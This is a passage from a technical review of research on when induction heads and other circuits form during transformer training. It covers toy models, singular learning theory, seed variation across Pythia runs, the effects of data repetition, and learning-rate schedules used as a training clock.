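| Previous-token head and matching | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| Copying | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about a quarter as long |
| Previous-token head and copying | Almost smoothly |

The results suggest that three parts of the circuit have to form: the previous-token head, matching (the induction head's query finds the right key), and copying (the induction head passes the label it finds to the output). Each part forms smoothly if the other two are already in place, but the change is abrupt when all three have to form together.

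The clamp that supplied the whole previous-token head also made the task a little easier, because the network no longer had to separate two kinds of information that it normally adds together in one hidden state. An abrupt drop still remained, so the previous-token head can't be the only cause.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the reason with a toy model that learns a product of three vectors. It is easier to follow with three single numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should be 1. The loss is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate proportional to

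$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as high. Each number therefore grows very slowly while the other two are small, and they speed each other up as they grow. The loss plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly, even though the numbers grow throughout.

The toy model also shows why circuits with more parts take longer to form. A small move of size $\varepsilon$ from zero in a good direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ if the circuit has two parts, and to $\varepsilon^3$ if it has three. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the third part makes the improvement ten times smaller. Smeared keys plausibly make the phase change happen earlier for a related reason, since the network has one fewer part to learn.

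Under this explanation, the timing can still depend on the learning rate. The plateau ends when the parts have grown enough, and in the toy model, doubling a small, constant learning rate roughly halves the number of updates this takes. The explanation therefore supports the view that there is no trigger, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the plateau ends after a fixed number of updates. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, as all their runs used the same learning rate.

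### How the data moves the date

They did vary the data. Increasing the number of different characters delayed the phase change, and so did increasing the number of labels. Clamping showed that the two delays have different causes. Matching took longer to learn with more characters, while copying took longer with more labels, and neither change slowed the other step. This makes sense, because the model has to tell more characters apart to match and reproduce more labels to copy.

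Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. That is a big extrapolation from a task that uses five labels by default, but it is specific enough to test.

These experiments are the best support for the positive half of the intrinsic view, that the data helps determine when a circuit forms. They also show that this timing depends on the slowest parts of the circuit, and that different properties of the data slow down different parts.

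The slow part would be hard to identify from ordinary checkpoints. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints of a normally trained network, gave each one perfect matching, and measured the remaining loss. By this measure, copying also seemed to appear abruptly, because the other parts delayed it in normal training. When matching is perfect from the start, the network learns copying smoothly.

In the same study, the researchers also trained networks with only one working head in the second layer. Each of the eight heads could learn the task, but the phase change came later than in the full network and at a different time for each head. The head that learned fastest on its own was also the first to become an induction head in the full network, but the second to emerge there was among the three slowest on its own. Individual heads therefore don't seem to follow a simple ranking by speed, though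 a fixed order is plausible for kinds of heads, since induction depends on previous-token heads.

### Singular learning theory

The nearest thing to a theoretical argument for a fixed date comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. A Bayesian learner doesn't make updates along a path. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the $n$ samples it has seen. Roughly speaking, it concentrates on the region of settings with the lowest free energy:

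$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Here $L$ is the loss in the region and $\lambda$ its local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that Wang and colleagues estimated for single heads. With few samples, a simple region with a higher loss can win. As $n$ grows, the first term grows faster than the second, and at some point a more complex region with a lower loss takes over. If the regions differ by $\Delta L$ in loss and $\Delta\lambda$ in complexity, the switch comes when

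$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\Delta \lambda}{\Delta L}$$

For example, a complexity difference of 10 and a loss difference of 0.01 give a switch at about 9,100 samples. Doubling the loss difference moves the switch to about 4,200 samples. The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula. If neural networks learned in this way, the timing of their phase changes would depend only on the data and the model.

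Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the theory as a guide for dividing actual training into stages. They estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and marked a new stage wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. They then checked what the model had learned in each stage.

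| Updates | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change that they could find |

Other random seeds gave similar stages, which is some evidence for a fixed order. The boundaries between stages were less consistent. In the original run, the model's complexity fell between updates 6,500 and 8,500. When Wang and colleagues trained three more copies with identical settings, some runs had no separate stage of falling complexity.

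The theory only weakly supports the claim that a transition happens at a fixed time. In the formula, $n$ counts the samples that a Bayesian learner has taken fully into account, but an optimizer that has seen the same samples may not have had time to reach the better region. Hoogland and colleagues say that the connection between Bayesian learning and optimization still has to be understood. The theory also does not easily explain the fall in complexity, because its standard transitions go from simpler to more complex solutions. They say that fully explaining stages in which complexity falls is an open problem.

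Neither study varied the learning rate schedule. Hoogland and colleagues compared runs with different random seeds, and warn that models trained with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) may develop differently. Their work therefore supports a fixed order across repeated runs of one set-up, but leaves open whether a different schedule would change that order.

Their dates do show that it matters whether "fixed" refers to updates or tokens. Induction heads formed between updates 8,500 and 17,000 in this model, but between about 1,000 and 3,000 in the small models of Olsson and colleagues. The windows are much closer in tokens, at about 0.9 to 1.7 billion in this model and 1 to 3 billion in the small models. This may partly be coincidence, since the models also differ in size, vocabulary and context length, but induction heads clearly don't form after the same number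 of updates in every model.

### Changing the conditions before the circuit forms

Hoogland and colleagues also found that the circuit's heads begin to work together well before the circuit is visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Between updates 900 and 6,500, the heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads started to write to and read from the same parts of the hidden state. If this preparation takes thousands of updates, conditions during that time could change when the circuit forms, even if nothing happens at the moment it forms.

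Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They trained copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order. In each copy except the control, they quadrupled the loss during one window of 500 updates on tokens that continue a repeated pattern, which induction heads help to predict.

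The control formed induction heads at about update 7,000. Adding the extra weight between updates 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made the heads form much sooner, as early as about update 5,000. Adding it between updates 2,000 and 2,500 had little effect on when they formed. In the earliest windows, the extra weight delayed the heads or prevented the model from forming stable ones.

A supporter of intrinsic timing can fairly object that changing the loss changes the task, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that the task determines when the heads form. The change also differs from raising the learning rate, which speeds up learning on every token. But the result does show that 500 updates under different conditions can shift when the heads form by about 2,000 updates, and that the effect depends on when those 500 updates come. It also gives reason to doubt that the schedule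 matters only through training speed. Pushing the model harder towards induction made the heads form earlier only when the push came late enough, and a simple rule that converts faster training into earlier formation would not have predicted the runs in which the push did harm.

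## Model size, data and random seed under a fixed schedule

To show that a new schedule changed when a circuit forms, an experiment must find a shift larger than the differences between runs that share a schedule. Those differences can come from the random seed, the size of the model or its training text. The seed alone can shift the timing by a few percent or scatter it across much of the training run, depending on what the researcher measures.

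### Four abilities in fifty training runs

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine new copies of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size with the originals. Runs of the same size share a schedule and differ only in their random seed. The seed sets both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches, so the runs can't show which of the two causes a difference.

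Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these runs to find out when four simple abilities appear. They tested each with a single prompt:

- **Copying.** The prompt gives a string that ends in 9, then the same string without the 9.
- **Completing a repeated word.** "Attention" appears once, split into two tokens, and later its first half appears again.
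- **Continuing a numbered list.**
- **Indirect object identification.** A sentence mentions John and Mary, and the model has to work out that Mary comes next.

An ability counted as learned if the right token ranked first at the last checkpoint. Its learning date was the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which that token ranked first and the checkpoint before it.

Models of the same size learned to copy at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, and the other three abilities showed the same trend. Averaging only the successful runs would understate how far the small models lag behind, because it leaves out the runs that never learned.

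Van der Wal and colleagues describe the same fifty runs as highly consistent. At every size, accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests improves mostly after about update 1,000. Only two runs, both 410M models whose loss had spiked during training, ended with unusual accuracy for their size.

The two descriptions are compatible, because an average over many questions can be stable while the individual answers vary. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs with different seeds gave the same answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near update 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. The common date is also approximate, because their accuracy tests used checkpoints at updates 512, 1,000 and 3,000 and then only every 10,000 updates. Warmup ended at the same update in all fifty runs, so the schedule could be one reason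 the runs share a date.

The random seed can also determine whether an ability forms at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. Across hundreds of seeds per model size, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump and concluded that the ability requires a minimum size.

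The same study reset the last attention layer and the readout of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, 80 times with different seeds, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models failed to relearn the answer format. At 10 percent they split into two groups, and above 20 percent all of them relearned it. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all relearned it at 10 percent. Raising the share of questions and using a larger model therefore had similar effects. But all the runs had a fixed length, so some of the models that failed might have relearned the format with more training.

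### Larger models learn earlier at lower learning rates

Higher learning rates do not explain the larger Pythia models' lead, because these models trained at lower rates than the smaller ones. The schedules have the same shape but lower peaks at larger sizes, so the 410M model trains at 30 percent of the 70M model's rate at every update. If a higher rate makes abilities appear earlier, the difference in rates should have helped the small models.

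The raw rates aren't perfectly comparable, because the same change to every weight usually affects the outputs of a wider network more, which is one reason engineers lower the rate for larger models. We therefore can't tell from these runs how big the lead would be with equally well-chosen rates, but a higher rate can't have produced it.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit from having more attention heads, since each head is another chance to find a useful attention pattern. They tested this on an artificial task in which every output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. A one-layer transformer could still learn the task when they divided its fixed total width into 128 heads of dimension 1. On a second task, which also required the model to infer a rule from the text, such small heads learned more slowly. Adding layers didn't help on the first task, and models with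 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 updates. The number of heads is a plausible explanation for the Pythia results, but Pythia models of different sizes also differ in many other ways.

### Borrowing attention from the next checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues studied what a model lacks just before it learns an ability by comparing the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then imposed one head's pattern at a time on the earlier checkpoint, without changing its weights, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.

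Imposing the attention patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the improvement, even though 16 heads are a small part of the network (the largest of these models has 384). For copying, the 16 included a head that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the earlier copy, much as in an induction circuit. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already perform most of the other computation, and mainly could not yet attend to the right positions.

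This is good evidence that attention was the last missing part. However, the patch brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint, at most 1,000 updates, and the experiment does not explain why these attention patterns formed tens of thousands of updates earlier with one seed than with another. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result, which makes a large effect more likely.

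### Repetition in the training data

Interest in how data affects these mechanisms goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), which trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. Each character kept its label throughout training, so a model could memorize the labels or look them up earlier in the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the character the model had to label had already appeared three times.

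In Chan and colleagues' task, models trained on more bursty sequences relied more on the context, and so did models trained on more kinds of character. Both properties were necessary. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, more kinds of character delayed induction heads. The difference makes sense because extra characters favoured using the context in Chan and colleagues' task by making memorizing harder, whereas Singh and colleagues had already ruled out memorizing by changing the labels with every sequence.

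Chan and colleagues used a single schedule for their data experiments and measured how strong the ability to use context was, not when it formed. They varied the peak learning rate and the warmup when they compared architectures. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, didn't learn to use context in any of 60 runs. Across this wide range of schedules, the architecture determined whether the ability formed.

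Aoyama and colleagues studied how repetition in ordinary text affects when induction heads start to form and, separately, how fast they grow. They cut web text into 64-token chunks and varied the share of chunks in which some pair of adjacent tokens occurs twice. When only 30 percent of chunks had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply, with a rank correlation of 0.93 ($p = 0.002$).

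The start of the rise didn't change detectably. Its correlation with repetition was $-0.64$ ($p = 0.12$), which points towards an earlier start with more repetition. With seven runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be significant at the 5 percent level, so this is weak evidence that repetition has no effect on the start. The result also depends on dating heads by the first knot of the curve. A threshold rule would probably have given the slower curves later dates.

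### When induction heads don't form

A further experiment tested how much repetition is necessary. Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability, $P_B$, is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C A B D, two of the six tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.33. The second A is followed by B again, but the second B is followed by D instead of C, so the reliability is 0.5.

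They generated text from the statistics of real token pairs while controlling both numbers, and trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination. They then fitted the best prefix-matching score at the end of training with

$$\mathrm{PS} = \sigma\bigl(4.299\,(0.472 \ln P_A + 1.251 \ln P_B + 2.322)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. Setting the predicted score to 0.5 gives the boundary:

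$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, for example, the boundary lies at a reliability of $0.156 \times 2.39$, or about 0.37. This boundary is approximate. At the same frequency, induction heads also formed at a reliability of 0.3, where the formula predicts a score of about 0.24, but not at 0.2 or 0.1.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the two values swapped, but induction heads formed only in the first case. This is plausible, because in the second case copying what followed last time is right only one time in ten.

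Near the boundary, other properties of the data also mattered. In fully artificial text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when a few tokens were very common, most were rare, and tokens fell into groups whose members behaved alike. All these models trained on a fixed amount of text, so a head that "never" forms is one that doesn't form within that amount.

### How data can set the length of a plateau

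Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer a theory of why such properties affect timing. Their model receives $T$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers, and has to compute an output from just one of them. It must learn which token to attend to and what to do with it. Let $\Delta a$ be the relevant token's lead in attention score over the others, and let $w$ measure how much of the right computation the model has learned. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

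$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

At first the relevant token gets only $1/T$ of the attention, so $w$ grows slowly, and $\Delta a$ can't grow until $w$ has. Then $w$ and $\Delta a$ speed each other up, as in the toy model of Singh and colleagues, and the plateau ends suddenly. The length of the plateau is proportional to $T\sqrt d$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the context, it gets $B$ times as much attention at the start, and the plateau is about $B$ times shorter.

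In plain gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, each update advances the time $t$ in these equations by about $\eta$. So even when the data determine the plateau's length in $t$, the number of updates it takes can still depend on the learning rate. Zucchet and colleagues caution that this simple relationship doesn't carry over to Adam.

They trained two-layer transformers with Adam at a constant rate of $10^{-4}$ and found a similar pattern with different exponents:

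$$\text{plateau length in updates} \approx 0.76\, d^{1.29} \left(\frac{T}{B}\right)^{0.80}$$

Doubling the context makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and showing the relevant token four times cuts it to about a third.

In a task that requires an induction head, the model reads pairs of tokens and then has to recall the partner of one of them. The length of the plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made the plateau last almost five times as many updates. But Zucchet and colleagues tuned the learning rate in this experiment, because harder versions of the task needed lower rates. Some of the extra delay may therefore come from the learning rate.

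Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence also made this ability appear up to 4 times earlier, and asking about two particular tokens more often across training made it appear up to 2 times earlier. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner, that failed on text without repetition.

Baherwani and colleagues tested more directly whether finding the right attention pattern causes the delay. In one of their artificial tasks, the plateau also grew with the length of the context, and with the longest contexts the models learned nothing in 10,000 updates. When the researchers nudged every head towards the correct pattern, the plateau lasted about 100 updates at any context length.

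In another experiment, 160M-parameter models trained briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, and then on web text with Pythia's usual warmup. They learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models without the extra training, even counting the additional tokens. They showed no consistent gain in continuing a numbered list. The experiment used only four seeds, so the first result is suggestive at best.

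### Why model size seems to matter only sometimes

Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when induction heads form, which seems to contradict the lead of the larger models in the fifty Pythia runs. One might say that the first study dates a head and the second a correct answer. That is part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size on the date for accuracy either. The studies differ in several other ways:

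| | Aoyama and colleagues | Baherwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test text | Repeated strings of random tokens | One prompt for each ability |
| Date | Start of the rise | First checkpoint with the right answer |
| Model sizes | 50 million to 7 billion | 14 million to 410 million |

The dating rule alone could produce the disagreement. If accuracy starts to rise at the same update in a small and a large model but climbs faster in the large one, dating by the start of the rise gives both models the same date. Dating by when a model gets a given prompt right tends to give the large model an earlier date.

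Baherwani and colleagues found that when a model learns to copy also depends on the prompt. In a string of random tokens, the earlier copy is almost the only clue to what comes next. An ordinary prompt also makes other continuations plausible, and the induction heads have to outweigh them. All ten 410M models copied correctly on the original prompt, but only seven did so on every prompt tried. Yet the sets of 16 most helpful heads overlapped across prompts almost five times as much as random sets would. The researchers suspect that a model separately learns how to copy and when to copy.

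The most likely interpretation is that induction heads start to form at about the same point in models of most sizes, but larger models use them to produce correct answers sooner and more reliably. Even the smaller models did learn early to complete a repeated word, which is the ability closest to plain induction. Nobody has yet confirmed this interpretation by measuring both attention and answers in the same set of runs.

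The random seed affects when induction heads form much less than when a model first answers a single prompt correctly. Aoyama and colleagues trained six combinations of batch size and context length with three seeds each, and dated induction heads by their attention. The standard deviation between seeds was about 2 to 16 percent of the date. Widely spaced checkpoints may hide some of the variation, since the runs with the largest batches had checkpoints about 190 updates apart and formed induction heads at roughly update 810. Even so, a few seeds per schedule should be enough to detect a shift of a third in when induction heads form, whereas differences between seeds could easily hide a shift of that size in the first right answer to a single prompt.

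## Accumulated learning rate as a clock

If a schedule affects when a circuit forms only by changing the speed of training, the circuit should form at the same accumulated learning rate under any schedule, given the same model and data. The accumulated learning rate is the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far. One run is therefore enough to calculate the update at which the circuit would form under another schedule.

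### One path at different speeds

If the learning rate is small, the gradient hardly changes from one update to the next. In plain gradient descent, one update at a rate of 0.002 then has almost the same effect as two updates at 0.001. In the limit of very small rates, the weights $\theta$ follow a smooth curve called gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = -\nabla L(\theta), \qquad s_t = \sum_{j<t}\eta_j$$

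The equation for the curve doesn't include the schedule, which only determines how many updates a run needs to reach a given accumulated learning rate $s$. If a circuit forms at some point $s^*$ on the curve, it forms there under every schedule, at the update where the sum reaches $s^*$. Changing the schedule can therefore change when circuits form, but not their order.

Real networks behave like this up to a point. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small image classifier at several constant learning rates, computing each gradient on the whole training set so that batches added no randomness. They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss. Plotted against the number of updates times the learning rate, each run's sharpness followed the same curve until it reached the largest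 value at which that run's learning rate is stable. However, sharpness is only one property of a network, and language models train on small batches, usually with Adam.

### How long a plateau lasts

A single weight is enough to show how a fixed path can include a long plateau. Suppose the weight $w$ grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\, a\, w, \qquad w(t) = w_0\, e^{\eta a t}$$

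Here $t$ counts updates, $w_0$ is the starting value, and $a$ measures how strongly the task favours a larger $w$. If the circuit works once $w$ reaches $w^*$, its formation date is

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(w^*/w_0)}{\eta\, a}$$

With $w_0 = 0.01$, $w^* = 1$, $a = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.001, the circuit forms at update 921. Halfway through those updates, $w$ is only 0.1, so most of the change comes late. If the learning rate is doubled, the circuit forms at about update 460. A second circuit with $a = 2.5$ would take twice as long as the first at either rate. The task and the starting weights therefore determine the order in which circuits form, while the update at which each one forms also depends on the learning rate. If the rate varies during training, the accumulated learning rate replaces $\eta t$ in the exponent.

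We might expect this kind of growth in attention because a match score multiplies a query by a key, so the gradient for the query weights contains the key weights as a factor, and vice versa. If both sets of weights start small, they grow slowly at first, like the factors in the toy model of Singh and colleagues.

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, proved that an induction head develops in this way in a very simple transformer. The model reads $L$ random numbers and has to produce two outputs. The first is the number two places before the last one. The second is what an induction head would compute, an average of the earlier numbers that favours those whose predecessor best matches the last number. The first layer trains alone until its head attends to the previous position, and then the second layer trains alone. The theorem divides the second layer's training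 into four phases:

1. **Partial learning.** The loss on the first output falls to 1 percent of its starting value or less, while the loss on the induction output is still at 99 percent or more.
2. **Plateau.** The induction loss barely moves, although the query and key weights are growing exponentially.
3. **Emergence.** The induction loss drops suddenly to 1 percent of its earlier value.
4. **Convergence.** Both losses approach zero.

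Up to constant factors, the plateau lasts for

$$T \approx \frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L}{(w^*)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the first output relative to the second, $w^*$ the final size of the query and key weights, and $\sigma$ the size of all the weights at the start. This is the one-weight formula again, with $a = (w^*)^2/\big((1+\alpha)^2 L\big)$. Doubling the length of the sequence doubles the plateau, and starting from weights of 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes it half as long again.

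$T$ is measured in accumulated learning rate, as in the equations of Zucchet and colleagues, so the plateau takes about $T/\eta$ updates if $\eta$ is small.

The proof covers a model with only six trainable numbers, so its exact formula probably doesn't hold for a language model. But Wang, E and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on Wikipedia text with plain stochastic gradient descent, updating both layers together. The loss again plateaued, then left the plateau as the query and key weights grew, slowly at first and then roughly exponentially.

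In a larger version of the artificial task, plain gradient descent was still on the plateau when the run ended, while Adam got past it after several shorter plateaus. Adam divides out the scale of the gradient, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient moves about as far per update as one with a large gradient. In that idealized case, the weight grows linearly instead of exponentially, and the timing still depends on the accumulated learning rate. But real gradients are noisy, and Adam's running averages cover a set number of recent updates whatever the learning rate, so accumulated learning rate predicts the timing less reliably than it does for plain gradient descent.

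### A fixed order in theory

A second theorem supports the claim about order more directly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a two-layer transformer that reads $N$ pairs of items and labels and then has to give the label of one item. The paper reduces the induction circuit to three numbers, one each for attention to the previous token, for matching, and for copying the label to the output. Each number emerges, by the paper's definition, when it first exceeds one half.

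Under gradient flow, the three numbers always emerge in the same order. Copying comes first, after a time proportional to $N$, because even untrained attention returns an average that includes the right label. Matching comes next, after a time proportional to $N^2$, because it depends on information about the preceding item, which the untrained first layer passes on only weakly. Attention to the previous token comes last, soon after the other two make it useful. The theorem assumes that only these three numbers can change, but a less constrained model developed in nearly the same way.

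The plateau here grows with the square of the context, but in the theorem of Wang, E and colleagues it grows only linearly. This is probably because their previous-token head is already complete when the second layer starts to learn, which removes one of the two weak signals.

The order seems to differ from that in the language models, where previous-token heads formed before induction heads. The two findings don't strictly conflict, since one concerns parts of a simplified circuit and the other concerns whole heads in a larger model. But they show that the order is fixed only for a given task and architecture.

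### Peak-rate-equivalent updates

To apply the clock to a real schedule, it helps to express the accumulated learning rate as a number of updates at the peak rate. Topollai and Choromanska use this measure, called peak-rate-equivalent updates, to work out how much early progress a longer warmup costs. During a linear warmup of $W$ updates, the rate at update $t$ is $t/W$ of the peak, and the sum of these fractions is about $t^2/2W$. At the end of warmup it is $W/2$, and from then on it rises by one per update:

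$$n(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{t^2}{2W} & t \le W \\[6pt] t - \dfrac{W}{2} & t > W \end{cases}$$

A circuit that needs $n$ peak-rate-equivalent updates therefore forms at step $\sqrt{2Wn}$ if this falls within warmup, and at step $n + W/2$ otherwise.

The dates in the next table are calculated from these formulas, not measured. The calculation uses a warmup of 1,430 updates, as in the Pythia models, and ignores the later decay, which is negligible this early in training. When the peak rate is four times as high, a circuit needs a quarter as many updates at that rate.

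| Peak-rate-equivalent updates needed | Warmup of 1,430 | Warmup of 715 | Warmup of 1,430, four times the peak rate | No warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 535 | 378 | 267 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,715 | 1,358 | 846 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,715 | 3,358 | 1,465 | 3,000 |

Halving the warmup makes the earliest circuit form 29 percent sooner, but the latest only 10 percent sooner. A circuit that forms after warmup in both runs forms sooner by half the difference in warmup length, or about 358 updates, however late it forms. Experiments on warmup should therefore measure circuits that form early, because differences between random seeds could easily hide a 10 percent shift.

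If a circuit forms during warmup, its formation date is proportional to the square root of $W/\eta_{\max}$, so quadrupling the peak learning rate only halves the date. Doubling the peak rate has the same effect as halving the warmup, since both double the slope of the ramp. The two changes give different dates only if one of the runs finishes warmup before the circuit forms.

With checkpoints only at powers of two, the shift from 535 to 378 would look like a halving, and the shift from 1,715 to 1,358 would not show up.

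The number of peak-rate-equivalent updates that a circuit needs also has to be measured in a run of the same model. By update 1,000, every Pythia model has done the equivalent of about 350 updates at its peak rate, but the accumulated learning rate is 0.35 in the 70M model and only 0.042 in the 12B model. If induction heads form at about that point in both, the smaller model needs about eight times the accumulated learning rate. This is consistent with using accumulated learning rate as a clock, because the two models follow different paths, but a total measured in a small model can't simply be applied to a large one.

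### The effective learning rate

The accumulated learning rate takes no account of how large the weights are. Transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before most layers, which partly cancels the overall scale of the weights. If the scale of a weight matrix didn't matter at all, only its direction would affect the output, and an update of a given size would turn a matrix of size 20 only half as far as one of size 10. The effective learning rate accounts for this:

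$$\eta^{\text{eff}}_t = \frac{\eta_t}{\lVert W_t\rVert}$$

The size $\lVert W_t\rVert$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the learning rate by this size suits Adam. In plain gradient descent, larger weights also make the gradient smaller, so the learning rate is divided by the square of the size.

Weights tend to grow during training, so the effective learning rate can fall even when the schedule holds the learning rate constant. Weight decay limits this growth and keeps the effective rate higher. Two runs with the same learning rate schedule but different weight decay can therefore learn at different speeds.

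Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how well this ratio accounts for the loss. They trained groups of models from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order. After warmup, the learning rate rose steadily in one run, fell steadily in another and oscillated in a third. After every update they rescaled the weight matrices so that the effective rate matched that of a reference run.

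The loss curves nearly coincided. Across 26 comparisons, the average gap in loss had a median of 0.0025 and was always below 0.005. In one of these set-ups, changing the random seed for the initial weights gave an average gap of 0.011, and changing the data order gave 0.016. The comparisons covered three optimizers, three text collections, and models from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

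Another experiment adjusted only the learning rate and left the sizes of the weights alone. A run without weight decay matched the loss curve of a run with weight decay to within 0.0048 on average, but its learning rate had to rise to about 0.04, more than 20 times the model's usual peak of 0.0018. The scheduled learning rate can therefore be a poor guide to how fast a model is learning unless one also knows how large its weights are.

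The match depends on the architecture. Removing the normalization of queries and keys raised the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When Liu and colleagues also fixed the trainable scale factors in the other normalization layers, the gap reached 0.018, which is larger than the differences between seeds. This is surprising, because fixing those factors should make the scale of the weights matter less. Liu and colleagues don't have an explanation yet.

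These comparisons don't directly test whether accumulated learning rate acts as a clock. They matched the effective rate at every update, so the runs had the same accumulated total at any given update. A direct test requires runs that reach the same total after different numbers of updates. The matching also started only after warmup, when some early circuits had probably formed.

Liu and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the accumulated learning rate, with a correction for noise. They then applied it to two runs that used a different method of controlling the size of the weights. The typical error was 0.25 with the ordinary learning rate and 0.02 with the effective rate, so the accumulated effective rate is clearly the better clock for runs that control their weights differently.

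### Noise at equal accumulated learning rate

The derivation from gradient flow ignores the randomness of batches. Each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, so each update adds an error to the weights with variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. The number of updates needed to increase the accumulated learning rate by a fixed amount is proportional to $1/\eta$, so the total variance added over those updates is proportional to $\eta/B$. A run with a lower learning rate therefore reaches the same accumulated learning rate with less noise.

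Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, measured how much this matters. They trained a 30-million-parameter language model for 196,608 updates at a constant learning rate, using plain stochastic gradient descent. They then copied the checkpoint into eleven runs that read the same stream of text but lowered the learning rate at different speeds:

$$\eta = \eta_0\, X^{-\vartheta}, \qquad X = 1 + \frac{s - s_{\text{fork}}}{1024\,\eta_0}$$

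Here $s_{\text{fork}}$ is the accumulated learning rate at the checkpoint, and $\vartheta$ ranged from 0, a constant rate, to 2. All eleven runs stopped at $X = 15$, so they added the same total. At the same accumulated learning rate, the runs that lowered the rate faster had lower losses, although the gain levelled off for the steepest schedules. The accumulated learning rate alone therefore did not determine the loss.

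The numbers of updates, calculated here from the formula for the schedule, show how different these runs were.

| $\vartheta$ | Final learning rate, relative to the start | Updates after the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 1/15 | 115,000 |
| 2 | 1/225 | 1,150,000 |

All eleven runs used the same batch size, so the run with the steepest schedule trained on about 80 times as much text as the run with the constant one. Its loss was lower because averaging the gradient over far more data reduced the noise per unit of accumulated learning rate. The experiment used one seed, but the order of the curves matched the theory's prediction.

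The result shows that the accumulated learning rate does not fully determine the loss, but it is weaker evidence about the first few thousand updates. The runs forked after a long stretch at a constant rate, when the fast early improvement had ended and noise probably accounted for much of the loss that a schedule could still remove. Early in training, most of the fall in loss comes from progress along the path, so the clock should be more accurate then. A high learning rate can also bring gains that appear in the loss only after the rate falls, which is another reason not to use the loss as a direct measure of progress.

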